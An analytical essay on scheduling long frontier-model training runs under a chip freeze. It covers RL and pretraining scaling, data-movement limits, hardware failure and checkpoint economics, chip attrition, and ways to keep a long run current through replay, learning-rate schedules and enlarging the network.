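A better recipe can raise the ceiling, but more training time can't. When Khatri and colleagues switched the model's final layer to more precise arithmetic, the estimated ceiling rose from a 52% success rate to 61%. It is therefore risky to start a very long reinforcement learning run without first comparing the ceilings of several recipes in shorter runs.

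A better starting model also helps. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that summarizes the same experiments, a much larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model's pretraining loss strongly predicts its performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning, with correlations of −0.93 to −0.99. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), the best model size rises predictably with training compute. A developer with eight extra months should therefore probably use some of them to pretrain a larger model, even if it cares mainly about skills that come from reinforcement learning.

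Long reinforcement learning runs can also narrow the range of strategies a model uses. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics for 200 steps, and the average number of different strategies it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On many mathematics tests, the trained model was more likely to succeed on its first attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning puzzle that the original model could rarely solve, both rates rose, and success within 1,024 attempts went from 34% to 51%.

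Performance on some tasks outside mathematics got worse. The researchers' fitted curves also predicted later performance better in some domains than in others. A developer that extends this phase by many months should therefore test a broad range of abilities along the way, since other abilities could decline even as mathematics scores rise.

### Where time has an advantage over chips

Months and chips are interchangeable in the compute identity, but for very large runs extra months are worth more.

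Training steps have to happen one after another, so more chips can help only by dividing each step's work into smaller pieces. Each chip then has less to calculate between exchanges of data, and eventually the chips spend much of their time waiting.

A larger batch would give the chips more tokens to process at each step. But beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, extra tokens barely improve the update, so the developer can't reduce the number of steps much further.

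Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimate that utilisation in a three-month run on H100s starts to fall seriously at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or 40 times the compute of Grok 4. Past that point, utilisation typically declines with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Doubling the chips then multiplies output by only 1.6 to 1.7, whereas doubling the length of the run still doubles it.

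At about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, extra chips stop helping altogether. This absolute limit follows from the time that signals need to travel and calculations need to start. Let b be the batch size in tokens, K the number of blocks of layers in the model and t₀ the minimum time for one matrix multiplication. Each step needs at least four multiplications per block, one after another. A model with N parameters and 20 tokens per parameter needs 20 × N / b steps, so:

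minimum run length = (20 × N / b) × 4 × K × t₀

With 100 blocks and a minimum of 9 microseconds per multiplication, each training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A three-month run therefore has time for at most about 2 billion steps, which at 4 million tokens per batch is enough to train a model with 430 trillion parameters.

The largest model size N that can be trained is proportional to the run length. Compute is proportional to N², because the data must grow in proportion to the model, so the limit on compute rises with the square of the run length. The amount of compute at which utilisation starts to fall rises at the same rate. A longer run lets each chip do more work, and it also lets the developer train a larger model, which keeps more chips busy.

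The table applies this rule to the three-month estimates. (The longer runs are calculations from the formulas of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, with batch size and number of blocks held constant.)

| Run length | Utilisation starts to fall | Extra chips stop helping |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^31 FLOP |
| 4 months | 3.6 × 10^28 | 4.0 × 10^31 |
| 12 months | 3.2 × 10^29 | 3.6 × 10^32 |
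| 24 months | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.4 × 10^33 |
| 36 months | 2.9 × 10^30 | 3.2 × 10^33 |

The developer with 100,000 B200s is far below these limits. Its four-month run uses 10^27 FLOP, about a 36th of the amount at which utilisation would fall. Tripling its chips would bring the run to a 12th of that amount. Training for 12 months on the original chips would use the same 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of the limit for a run of that length. Data movement therefore gives a developer of this size little reason to prefer a longer run over more chips, although it would matter for runs dozens of times larger.

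The limits are uncertain, mainly because they depend on the square of the batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. If it grows at closer to the cube root, as DeepSeek had reported, utilisation would stay high until about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, and extra time would have no advantage over extra chips for any run now expected.

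Newer measurements fall between the two assumptions. Schaipp found that the best batch size grows with the number of training tokens to the power of 0.57 and doesn't depend on model size. A law quoted in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives a power of 0.47 for the critical batch size. If the data grow with the square root of compute, these correspond to powers of 0.28 and 0.24 of compute, compared with the assumed one sixth (0.17) and one third (0.33). For a run on 58 trillion tokens, the two laws suggest batches of about 40 and 70 million tokens, at least ten times the 4 million used in the table. The true limits are therefore probably well above those in the table.

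Large clusters may still be hard to use well at the beginning of a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that the critical batch size is close to zero at the start of training, rises quickly and then levels off. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model to a slightly better result in 43% fewer steps by starting with small batches and enlarging them later. This early phase would take up only a small part of a run lasting a year or more.

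## Counting the cost of hardware failures

A 12-month run delivers three times the compute of a four-month run only if every chip works the whole time. On a large cluster, something breaks every few hours. Most failures interrupt training until the operators restart or replace the faulty machine. A few destroy a chip. Interruptions lower the run's effective training time, the share of calendar time in which training makes progress. Permanent losses keep reducing the number of working chips, so a longer run loses a larger share of its compute to them.

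### How one failure stops a whole run

Developers usually train large models synchronously. In each step, every chip processes its part of the batch, the chips exchange results, and all apply the same update before starting the next step. If one chip fails, the others have to wait, and they usually can't continue without it because it held part of the model.

The training program saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. After a failure, the operators or their software find the faulty machine, replace it with a spare, reconnect all the chips, load the last checkpoint and repeat the training steps that came after it. The developer loses time saving checkpoints, restarting and repeating work.

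Spare machines shorten the restart, and a run doesn't need many of them. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps enough tested machines on standby to cover 99% of cases, which is four spares for a job on 1,024 machines. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates that a cluster of a million chips would need 480 spare machines out of 125,000 if each replacement took a day. At the same failure rate, the developer with 100,000 B200s would need about 48.

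*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) gives a less favourable estimate, based on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. It projected that large jobs on such hardware would need 5–20% more machines than they use, as spares. Repairs at Delta were slow, with up to 48 hours needed to take a machine out of service and restart it. In a stock freeze, the spares must come from chips the developer already owns, so slow repairs leave fewer chips for the run.

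### The best checkpoint interval

Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work after each failure. Let c be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, t the time between checkpoints, g the number of chips and λ the failure rate per chip. Then:

share of time lost = c/t + gλt/2

The first term is the time spent saving. In the second, gλ is the failure rate of the whole cluster, and each failure wipes out half an interval of work on average. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives:

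−c/t² + gλ/2 = 0, so t = √(2c/(gλ))

Substituting this into the first formula gives the smallest possible loss, √(2cgλ). The rule comes from a 1974 paper by Young and holds when failures are much rarer than checkpoints.

Epoch AI applied it to Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. That is one for every 50,000 chip-hours or so, or one every three hours for the whole cluster. A checkpoint had to store three numbers of four bytes each for 405 billion parameters, or 4,860 gigabytes. At two terabytes per second, saving it took 2.43 seconds. The calculation is then:

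t = √(2 × 2.43 s × 50,000 h × 3,600 s/h / 16,384) ≈ 231 seconds

Meta should therefore have saved checkpoints about every four minutes, and it would then have lost 2.1% of its time to saving them and repeating work.

This figure leaves out restart time. If each restart takes time u, the loss rises by gλu. The best interval between saves stays the same, because u doesn't depend on how often the program saves. Epoch AI estimates that loading the checkpoint took about five minutes. With one failure every three hours, that adds 2.7% and brings the total loss to about 5%.

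Newer systems can save training progress with very little slowdown. ByteDance's system keeps copies in the memory of other machines, so it can save after every step while slowing training by less than 1%. After a failure, the run then has to repeat at most one step, and most of the remaining lost time comes from restarting.

### Why the loss doesn't depend on run length

None of these formulas includes the length of the run. At Llama 3's failure rate, a one-year run on the same chips would have about 2,800 interruptions instead of 419, but it would also be 6.8 times as long, so the share of time lost to failures would be the same.

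Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, reached the same result with a formula that includes restarts. For a long run that doesn't have to queue for its chips, it is:

effective training time ≈ [1 − gλ(u + t/2)] / (1 + c/t)

With the Llama 3 figures and a five-minute restart, this gives 95%.

Tripling the number of chips triples the rate of failures. This multiplies the loss from saving and repeating work by √3 and the loss from restarts by at least three. Restarts also take longer on a bigger cluster because more chips have to reconnect.

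In practice, failure rates vary over time. Kokolis and colleagues followed two of Meta's research clusters, with 24,000 A100 chips in total, for 11 months. On the larger cluster, the monthly average ranged from 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 machines per day. A driver bug caused one surge, and a few machines with bad network links caused another. If each restart took ten minutes, a run on 16,384 chips would lose about 4% of its time at the low rate and 25% at the high one. The rate changed with particular faults and showed no steady rise. A year-long run would include both good and bad months, so the share of time it loses should be easier to predict than for a short run.

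ByteDance's three-month training run is the closest to a test of a long run. The company trained a model with more than 70 billion parameters on 9,600 Nvidia Hopper chips. Its software handled 175 incidents, about two a day, and the cumulative share of time spent on effective training reached up to 97%. That share slipped slightly towards the end, which Wan and colleagues attribute partly to bugs in a new feature for long documents. They also say that prolonged training had made the cluster more prone to failures. The small decline is a reason to doubt that the failure rate stays constant, though it doesn't show what would happen over two or three years.

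### More chips or more months

The best evidence on larger clusters comes from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) first describes a recurring job on about 32,000 chips, which had an effective training time of 95–97%. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which at eight chips per server is about nine a day in total. Hardware caused 78% of them, and the most common cause was the chips' high-bandwidth memory.

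Meta expected a cluster of 100,000 chips to fail every 18 minutes and take up to ten minutes to restart fully. If a restart took the full ten minutes, only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44%, would be left for training. Much of the restart time came from the size of the cluster. Setting up communication between the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart could also take several minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a normal step.

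Meta's new method divides the cluster into groups, each with a complete copy of the model. The groups train on different data and combine their results after each step. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the others keep training. The restarted group copies the current state from a group that kept running and contributes nothing to the step during which it catches up.

In a test on 98,000 H100s in 12 groups, researchers deliberately shut down one group. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that a failure would stop the whole cluster for about three minutes, after which 11 of the 12 groups would train for the remaining seven minutes of the repair. Effective training time is then:

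(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

This is a projection from one short test. The failure stopped training for about three minutes, and bringing the group back added another 100 seconds. The team traced half of the first delay to a bug and a feature that smooths power consumption. It found fixes for both but hadn't repeated the test. The projection's three-minute total seems to assume that the fixes work, since the delays as measured would give only 72%.

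The 18-minute figure may also be too pessimistic. It matches the failure rate of the older A100 research clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied. Scaling up the rate from Meta's own 32,000-chip job gives about 50 minutes, and Llama 3's rate gives 30. The table shows how much this matters. (These are calculations for 100,000 chips. They use Meta's recovery times and leave out saving and repeated work.)

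| Time between failures | Everything restarts | One group restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 44% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 88% |
| 50 minutes | 80% | 93% |

Now compare 98,000 chips running for four months with 32,000 running for 12. On paper, the two runs are almost the same size. (The last column multiplies chips by months and by effective training time, using 96% for the smaller cluster and Meta's 18-minute estimate for the larger one.)

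| Run | Effective training time | Productive chip-months |
|---|---|---|
| 98,000 chips for 4 months, everything restarts | 44% | 172,000 |
| 98,000 chips for 4 months, one group restarts | 80% | 314,000 |
| 32,000 chips for 12 months | 96% | 369,000 |

The smaller cluster gets more than twice as much done as the larger one does with ordinary restarts, and 18% more than the larger one does with Meta's new method. If failures at 98,000 chips came every 50 minutes, the 18% lead would shrink to about 1%. Extra months are therefore worth more than extra chips when restarts are slow, but better recovery removes most of this advantage.

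Epoch AI is more optimistic about very large clusters. It concludes that a cluster would need about 70 million chips before the time between failures fell to the time needed to save a checkpoint. That limit is based only on how fast the cluster can save. By Epoch AI's formula, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 5% of its training time to saving and repeating work, while Meta estimates that it would lose 56% to restarts.

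Restarts should keep getting faster. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a system that keeps the training state in memory when a process crashes and has a second process ready on the same machine to take over. On clusters of up to 72 A100s, it recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best existing systems. In a simulation with 131,072 chips and a failure every ten minutes, it kept effective training time above 95%. It works only for failures that leave the hardware usable, so a developer would still need spare hardware for the rest.

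### Silent data corruption

Some faults do more harm in a longer run. One is silent data corruption, in which a chip calculates wrong numbers without reporting an error. Its causes include manufacturing defects that testing missed and the ageing of the chip. Because training constantly combines results from all the chips, one bad machine can spoil the whole model.

The number of silent corruption events should depend on the number of chips multiplied by time. Spreading the same work over fewer chips and more months therefore makes little difference, but a developer that keeps the same number of chips and trains for longer will have more events. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) quotes two industry figures. Meta attributed six interruptions during Llama 3's training to silent corruption, or one every nine days. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.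 At Llama 3's rate, a four-month run would have about 13 such interruptions and a 12-month run about 41.

These counts include only the corruption that someone noticed. The obvious sign is that the measured error suddenly jumps or stops being a valid number. Meta's 32,000-chip job had 37 interruptions of this kind, which engineers traced to seven machines. Some investigations took several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped to enormous values. The engineers identified the machine that held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

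ByteDance found that Nvidia's standard diagnostic tool caught only 70% of bad chips. The company therefore has each machine run the same small training step and compares the results bit by bit. If this doesn't find the fault, it divides the machines into groups, runs a reduced version of the real job on each group and notes which one fails. It then regroups the machines so that no two from the same group stay together, and repeats the test. The faulty machine is the only one that was in both failing groups. On average, ByteDance needed 71 minutes to resolve an incident with invalid numbers, compared with a minute and a half for an ordinary chip error.

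Tyagi and colleagues studied the effect of leaving a faulty chip in a training run. They simulated defects in the H100's design, recorded the resulting errors, and inserted the same error patterns into 7,664 complete training runs. The models were versions of GPT-2 with 124 million and 355 million parameters, each trained on 16 chips. Depending on the number format, 57–76% of the runs ended with a prediction error within 1% of normal. Most of the others crashed or ended with a visibly worse model.

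In some runs, the error curve stayed close to normal while the parameters drifted further and further from those of a fault-free run. Models from these runs did worse on two language tests. A developer can't rely on the error curve alone, so it should test the model regularly and keep old checkpoints in case it has to go back several weeks.

Two findings are more reassuring for long runs. Defects that affected 1% of steps or fewer did not measurably change the final prediction error. Defects that began early did more damage than those that began later, and extending a run adds only later steps. Each chip in a frontier run also contributes far less than a sixteenth of the result, which should dilute some errors. But the models tested were about a thousand times smaller than Llama 3 405B, and the larger of the two had more hidden damage.

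Damage from hardware failures is easier to notice when training uses 8-bit arithmetic. In the smaller model, 42% of the 8-bit runs crashed, but only 0.5% finished with a worse model. With one of the 16-bit formats, 17% crashed and 11% finished with a worse model. A crash wastes time, but the developer notices it and can return to a good checkpoint.

### Software changes and accidents

Engineers keep changing the training software during a run. Across 778,135 ByteDance training jobs of all sizes, 17% of incidents were deliberate restarts to change code or data. Meta had 47 planned interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training, almost one a day, for updates to drivers and other software. New code can introduce bugs, and in ByteDance's two large production jobs, engineers resolved 7% and 11% of incidents by going back to an older version of the code.

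The changes that ByteDance made during the three-month run raised utilisation to 1.25 times its initial level, and those it made during a separate one-month run raised it to 1.58 times. Such gains are well worth a few minutes of restarting, especially when no new chips are arriving. Changes to the training recipe are harder to make mid-run because they can alter what the model learns.

The number of site-wide outages during a run depends on how long the run lasts rather than on how many chips it uses. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, or one every 107 days. Three were due to network problems, two to the file system, two to maintenance, and one to a tornado that disturbed the power supply. At that rate, a four-month run would have about one outage, a 12-month run three or four, and a 36-month run ten. Most outages stop work for hours or days, a small part of a year-long run.

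A fire or an earthquake could do much more damage than ordinary hardware failures. A power cut would erase checkpoints held in the memory of neighbouring chips, so the developer needs regular copies in permanent storage, preferably at another site. These copies would save the run's progress, but after a disaster during a freeze, the developer could resume only if it had enough chips elsewhere.

### How many chips fail for good

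The stock of chips shrinks only through failures that no one can repair. No developer publishes that rate, but the records of interruptions give a rough upper estimate. Meta's own report on Llama 3 attributed 148 of the 419 interruptions to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' memory. If every one of these 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the loss over a year would have been:

220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 = 9.1%

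Many of those chips were probably returned to service. Nvidia's recent chips have spare rows of memory that can replace faulty ones, and a reset often clears other errors. In two studies cited by Kim and colleagues, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% and 73% of failures. If the same shares applied to Llama 3's chip and memory faults, the loss would fall to 7% or 2.5% a year, even if every remaining fault permanently disabled a chip. The count may also include the same chip more than once. At Delta, a single chip produced 99% of one type of memory error.

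The same calculation for Meta's newer job, with 205 chip and memory faults among 678 interruptions, gives only 3.2% a year. Salpekar and colleagues say earlier work on specific faults and faster removal of bad chips had made computing faults rarer. Part of the difference therefore reflects better management rather than longer-lasting chips.

Delta's records are closer to a count of chips that needed replacing. In 855 days, six of its 848 A100 and A40 chips had memory errors too severe for automatic correction, mostly during the initial test phase. That is 0.3% a year. The figure covers only one type of fault, and the chips were in use about half the time. Kim and colleagues also cite a finding that such errors are 3.2 times as frequent on H100s as on A100s, which would bring the rate to about 1% a year.

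None of these records covers a chip's later years. The best long-term data are from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia chips. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 19,319 chips from the older of its two batches, of which 4,220 (22%) failed. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis, covers more than 100,000 years of combined chip operation, which makes the average failure rate about 4% a year.

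Failures bunched at an age of around three and a half years, largely because of a defective resistor on the circuit board. By early 2017, the operators had replaced about 8,500 chips. They couldn't replace every chip because Nvidia no longer made the part, so they chose the ones most likely to fail. The failure rate would have been higher if they hadn't removed many chips before they broke. Few of the newer chips failed before the machine was shut down.

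| Evidence | Implied loss per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, chip and memory faults | 9% | Many of the chips probably survived |
| Meta's 32,000-chip job, same faults | 3% | Many of the chips probably survived |
| Titan, older batch | about 4% | One defective part, and many early replacements |
| Delta, severe memory errors | 0.3% | Only one type of fault, and lighter use |

Estimates of how long AI chips last range from about three years to much longer, partly because people define "last" differently. Companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. If hardware stops improving, there are no better chips to replace them with, so only physical failure matters.

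If chips lasted three years on average and failed at a constant rate, a third of the stock would fail each year. At that rate, about 800 chips would have failed during 54 days of Llama 3's training, nearly twice the number of unexpected interruptions from all causes. Chips could still last three years on average if they ran well at first and then wore out within a short period, as many of Titan's did. Delta's chips showed no such surge in memory failures in their first 2.3 years, but that is too short to rule one out.

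### How much compute permanent losses cost

If chips fail at a constant rate d and nobody replaces them, a run of T years keeps this share of its nominal compute:

(1 − e^(−d × T)) / (d × T)

The loss is smaller than the final drop in the number of chips, because a chip that fails halfway through has already done half its work. The table applies the formula to different rates. (These are calculations for a shrinking stock. The last row is the constant-rate version of a three-year life.)

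| Chips lost per year | 1-year run | 2-year run | 3-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 9% | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| 33% | 85% | 73% | 63% |

At a failure rate of 9% a year, runs of one, two and three years give 2.9, 5.6 and 8.0 times the compute of a four-month run on the same chips, instead of 3, 6 and 9 times. Attrition at this rate is therefore a minor problem and barely changes the best run length. A late wave of failures like Titan's would be more serious for a three-year run, especially if the chips were already a year or two old when it started.

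The software also has to cope with a falling number of chips, and Meta's method of training in groups could help. A cluster of 98,000 chips that lost 9% a year would lose about 8,500 in the first year, roughly one group of 8,192. The run could continue with 11 groups instead of 12. In trials on 256 chips, Meta's researchers repeatedly removed up to three groups at a time, sometimes for thousands of steps, and found no lasting effect on the model's quality.

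A developer can also slow the losses. Ostrouchov and colleagues found that the reliability of Titan's chips depended strongly on how well the cooling system removed their heat. Improving cooling or running chips slightly slower might therefore be worthwhile during a freeze, although Titan's chips were several generations older than today's. Titan also benefited from three rounds of repairs, two on the chips' mechanical assembly and one on their circuit boards.

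### Shortages of other parts

A chip is useless without a working server, network and power supply. In Meta's 32,000-chip job, network switches and cables caused 5.3% of interruptions, and storage drives caused 4.4%. Faults in devices on the servers' internal connections, including drives and AI chips, caused 18%. Cooling systems and ordinary server memory caused only 0.3% each. Many of these faults needed only a restart or a software fix, but some parts would wear out and need replacing.

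The loss of a cheap part can leave many working chips idle. In its tests of rare disasters, ByteDance assumed that one failed switch would take 32 machines offline. If a war cut off Taiwan, new switches would become scarce along with new AI chips, because TSMC also makes most of the high-speed chips inside switches. A developer also can't replace high-bandwidth memory separately once its spare rows run out, because manufacturers build it into the same package as the processor.

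Servers make the problem worse because they typically hold eight AI chips each. Suppose chips fail independently at 9% a year and a server is useless to the run unless all eight work. After one year, 51% of the servers would have at least one dead chip, or 21% if chips failed at 3% a year. The developer could avoid most of this loss by moving good chips out of damaged servers to complete others, or by adapting its software to use servers with seven chips. The estimates of 96%, 92% and 88% therefore assume that the developer can recombine working parts, or has bought enough spare boards, switches and drives before the supply stops.

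## Keeping a long run up to date

Even if a 12-month run loses little time to failures, its model may be out of date when it finishes. A developer can limit this by changing the run along the way. If those changes preserve most of the value of the earlier training, the best run can be much longer than 10.9 months.

### Three kinds of staleness

The developer can measure how much compute an old recipe wastes by testing it against the best current one, as it would when choosing a start date. If algorithms improve 3× a year and the developer adopts none of the progress during a 12-month run, by the end the old recipe should need about three times as much compute as the current one for the same result.

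Old data leave gaps in what the model knows. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, measured this with 114 monthly collections of web text from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models on data up to one month and tested them on text from other months. Each score was then compared with that of a reference model trained on the whole period:

regret(i, j) = loss on month j after training up to month i − reference model's loss on month j

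A model's average regret on the months after its training data ended measures how badly it has aged. A regret of 0.1 means that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is about 10% higher. For one of the best methods tested, the average was 0.21 on documentation for PyTorch, a fast-changing programming library, and 0.16 on programming questions from Stack Overflow. It was 0.07 on Wikipedia facts that had changed, 0.04 on documentation for the older library NumPy, and slightly below zero on mathematics questions. Some of these tests used text written many years after the training data, so a model that is one year out of date should do better. Developers of coding models still have more reason to worry about old data than developers of mathematics models.

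The third problem is that a good model can reach users late. One measure of this delay is the age of the recipe behind the model they are using. Suppose a developer trains models one after another, fixes each recipe at the start of its run, and releases each model when the run ends. With runs of length L, the recipe is L old at release and 2L old when the next model replaces it. Its average age while in use is therefore 1.5L, which is 6 months for 4-month runs and 18 months for 12-month runs. Releasing intermediate versions of a long run gives users some of the benefit of the extra compute early, and it also lowers the recipe's average age if those versions include newer methods.

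### What a developer can change during a run

| Change | Can it join a run under way? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faster code | Yes | New bugs |
| Data mixture | Yes | The model may forget older material |
| Learning rate, batch size and similar settings | Yes | A bad choice can do lasting damage |
| Number format | Usually | Very low precision may need a redesigned network |
| Later training stages | Yes, until they begin | They can't fully make up for a weak base model |
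| More parameters | Partly | The enlarged model may learn more slowly than a new one |
| New architecture | Rarely without loss | Old parameters may not fit the new design |
| New tokeniser | Rarely without loss | The model has to relearn its inputs and outputs |

Faster code is the easiest improvement to adopt because it needn't affect what the model learns. ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back several steps after such a change and check that the new code reproduces the old loss curve bit for bit. Wan and colleagues found that updating code on machines already in use took about a minute on 16,384 chips, compared with 13 minutes for a full restart. Less urgent updates wait until the next hardware failure stops the run, or for at most 24 hours by default.

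Changes to the data are already part of the plan. Wan and colleagues describe a typical recipe with five stages:

1. A small text-only run tests changes to the algorithm.
2. The full cluster trains on a broad collection of text.
3. The developer gives more weight to science, code and mathematics, or adds images and other media.
4. The model learns to handle longer documents, for example 256,000 tokens instead of 8,000.
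5. An optional final stage uses selected or synthetic data to stabilise the result.

A developer can start a run before settling its last three stages. In a 12-month run, the developer could choose the data for those stages many months after the start and save the newest text for the end.

### Training without a fixed end date

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters. Most developers lower it along a cosine curve that ends near zero on a date chosen in advance. If they decide to train longer, the rate is already too low for the model to learn much, and raising it can undo some of what it has learned.

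A newer schedule, warmup-stable-decay, mostly avoids this problem. The learning rate rises quickly, stays constant for most of the run, and falls during roughly the last 10%. To extend the run, the developer returns to a checkpoint from before the rate began to fall and continues at the constant rate.

The same method allows early releases. At any checkpoint, the developer can make a copy, lower its learning rate and finish it as a usable model, then resume the main run from the original. But the training done on the copy doesn't carry over to the main run. If a developer wanted finished models after 4 and 8 months' worth of training in a 12-month run, finishing the two copies would take 0.4 and 0.8 months, together a tenth of the year's computing.

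Averaging could avoid this problem. The developer keeps the learning rate above zero and maintains a running average of the parameters from recent steps. The average smooths out the noise that a falling learning rate would remove, so it can serve as a finished model at any time.

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, tested this on a 150-million-parameter model trained for up to 32 times the Chinchilla length and a 300-million-parameter model trained for up to 16 times. For comparison, they trained a separate model for each length with a carefully tuned cosine schedule. A single run with averaging came close to the cosine results at almost every length, whether the learning rate stayed constant or fell slowly with the square root of time. Settings chosen at 4 times the Chinchilla length continued to work up to the longest runs.

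The experiment suggests that a developer could start a run before knowing when a hardware freeze will end. But its models were thousands of times smaller than frontier models, and it tested longer training, not new data.

### Continued pretraining with replay

To add new data, a developer can resume pretraining on a mixture of new and old text. The old part, called replay, protects against forgetting. The usual steps are:

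1. Load the trained model and raise its learning rate.
2. Train on the new data mixed with some of the old data.
3. Lower the learning rate again.
4. Test the model on both old and new material.

The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) reports that Ibrahim and colleagues used this method on models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters and found almost no loss of performance on the original data. Another survey, *Beyond Static Models* (2026), describes models that were adapted to new languages this way and did better than models trained from scratch.

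In the most relevant test, Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from May 2013, then updated it 113 times, once for each later month. The initial training and updates used 440 billion tokens in total. Training seven models from scratch instead, about one every two years, used 1.16 trillion tokens, or 2.6 times as much compute.

The best all-round method on web text split each update evenly between new data and replay, and lowered the peak learning rate with each update. The table shows the average regret for this method, for the same schedule without replay, and for the retrained series.

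| Method | Older months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates without replay | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Updates with replay | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Continued training with replay therefore used much less compute than retraining, while performing equally well on old text and better on current text. Without replay, the model forgot a lot, but replay also slowed learning in fast-changing fields. It worsened results on PyTorch and Stack Overflow and improved them on NumPy and mathematics.

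The 2.6× saving applies to a developer that needs an up-to-date model throughout the eleven years. For a developer that needs only the last model, the comparison is less favourable to continued training. The last retrained model used 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continued one. When Li and colleagues limited the continued model to 220 billion tokens, it did worse than the retrained model on web text. Even with 440 billion, the method in the table averaged 49.3% on 22 general tests, compared with 50.6% for the last retrained model.

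Part of that gap may come from the old starting point. In another experiment, the researchers continued training the model trained on 2013 data with all the later months at once, but it reached only 49.9%.

The best learning rate also depends on the size of the update. Ibrahim and colleagues recommended raising it to about its original peak, but Li and colleagues' small monthly updates worked best at one thirtieth of that peak. Replay could also become more efficient. *When to Review* (2026) points out that replaying old examples at random wastes time on those the model remembers well. It proposes scheduling replay according to how well the model retains each example, as is done with flashcards.

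### Enlarging a trained network

A developer may find halfway through a run that a larger model would use the remaining compute better. It can add parameters without immediately changing the model's behaviour. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to widen a layer. Suppose an input x passes through two layers:

y = W₁x + b₁, then z = W₂y + b₂

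The developer adds new units to y, giving the connections into them random values and setting the connections out of them to zero. The new units then produce different outputs from one another, but the zero connections keep those outputs from changing z. As training continues, the outgoing connections move away from zero wherever the new units help.

A developer can also make a model deeper by copying its layers and stacking the copies on top. This usually changes the model's output at first, but it gives the new layers a better starting point than random values would.

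Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, tested how well such models learn afterwards. They did more than 450 training runs with models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. In the first stage, a model trained on D₁ tokens of general text. In the second, they either enlarged it or moved it to code or mathematics, and trained it on another D₂ tokens. This formula fitted the results best:

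loss = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ × log D₁) + E

More training in the first stage gives the second stage a better start (the effect of α₁) but makes the loss fall more slowly as D₂ grows (the effect of α₃). The slowdown was stronger for enlarged models than for those that only received new data, and replay didn't remove it.

One test compared a new 1-billion-parameter model with one that had been enlarged from 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters by stacking. The enlarged model was better after a short second stage of training, but as that stage grew longer, its earlier training became a handicap and the new model overtook it. This happened even though the comparison didn't count the enlarged model's first stage as part of its training.

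Enlarging a model early in a long run is therefore risky. The formula also predicts that a heavily trained base will eventually fall behind a lightly trained one. Liew and Kato looked for this effect in a small model trained on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but random variation hid any difference.

### New training on an old base model

Developers can also leave the base model mostly as it is and improve the stages that follow. For example, Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor continued pretraining the model on data that was mostly code. It used most of the compute for this stage on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then trained more briefly on sequences of up to 256,000. After a short stage on example coding tasks, it applied reinforcement learning.

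To test whether the continued pretraining was worthwhile, the developers also gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it before reinforcement learning. They found that the versions that were better at predicting code also got better results after reinforcement learning.

Later stages improve some abilities much more than others. *K2-V2* (2025) gives scores for a 70-billion-parameter model before and after four such stages. The model's score rose from 26% to 55% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 68% to 93% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, it rose only from 74% to 75%.

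If hardware stopped improving, a developer could build several releases on one strong base model and use its chips for later stages of training. This would help most with reasoning and coding. To improve broad knowledge, the developer would probably need to do more pretraining or train a new base model.

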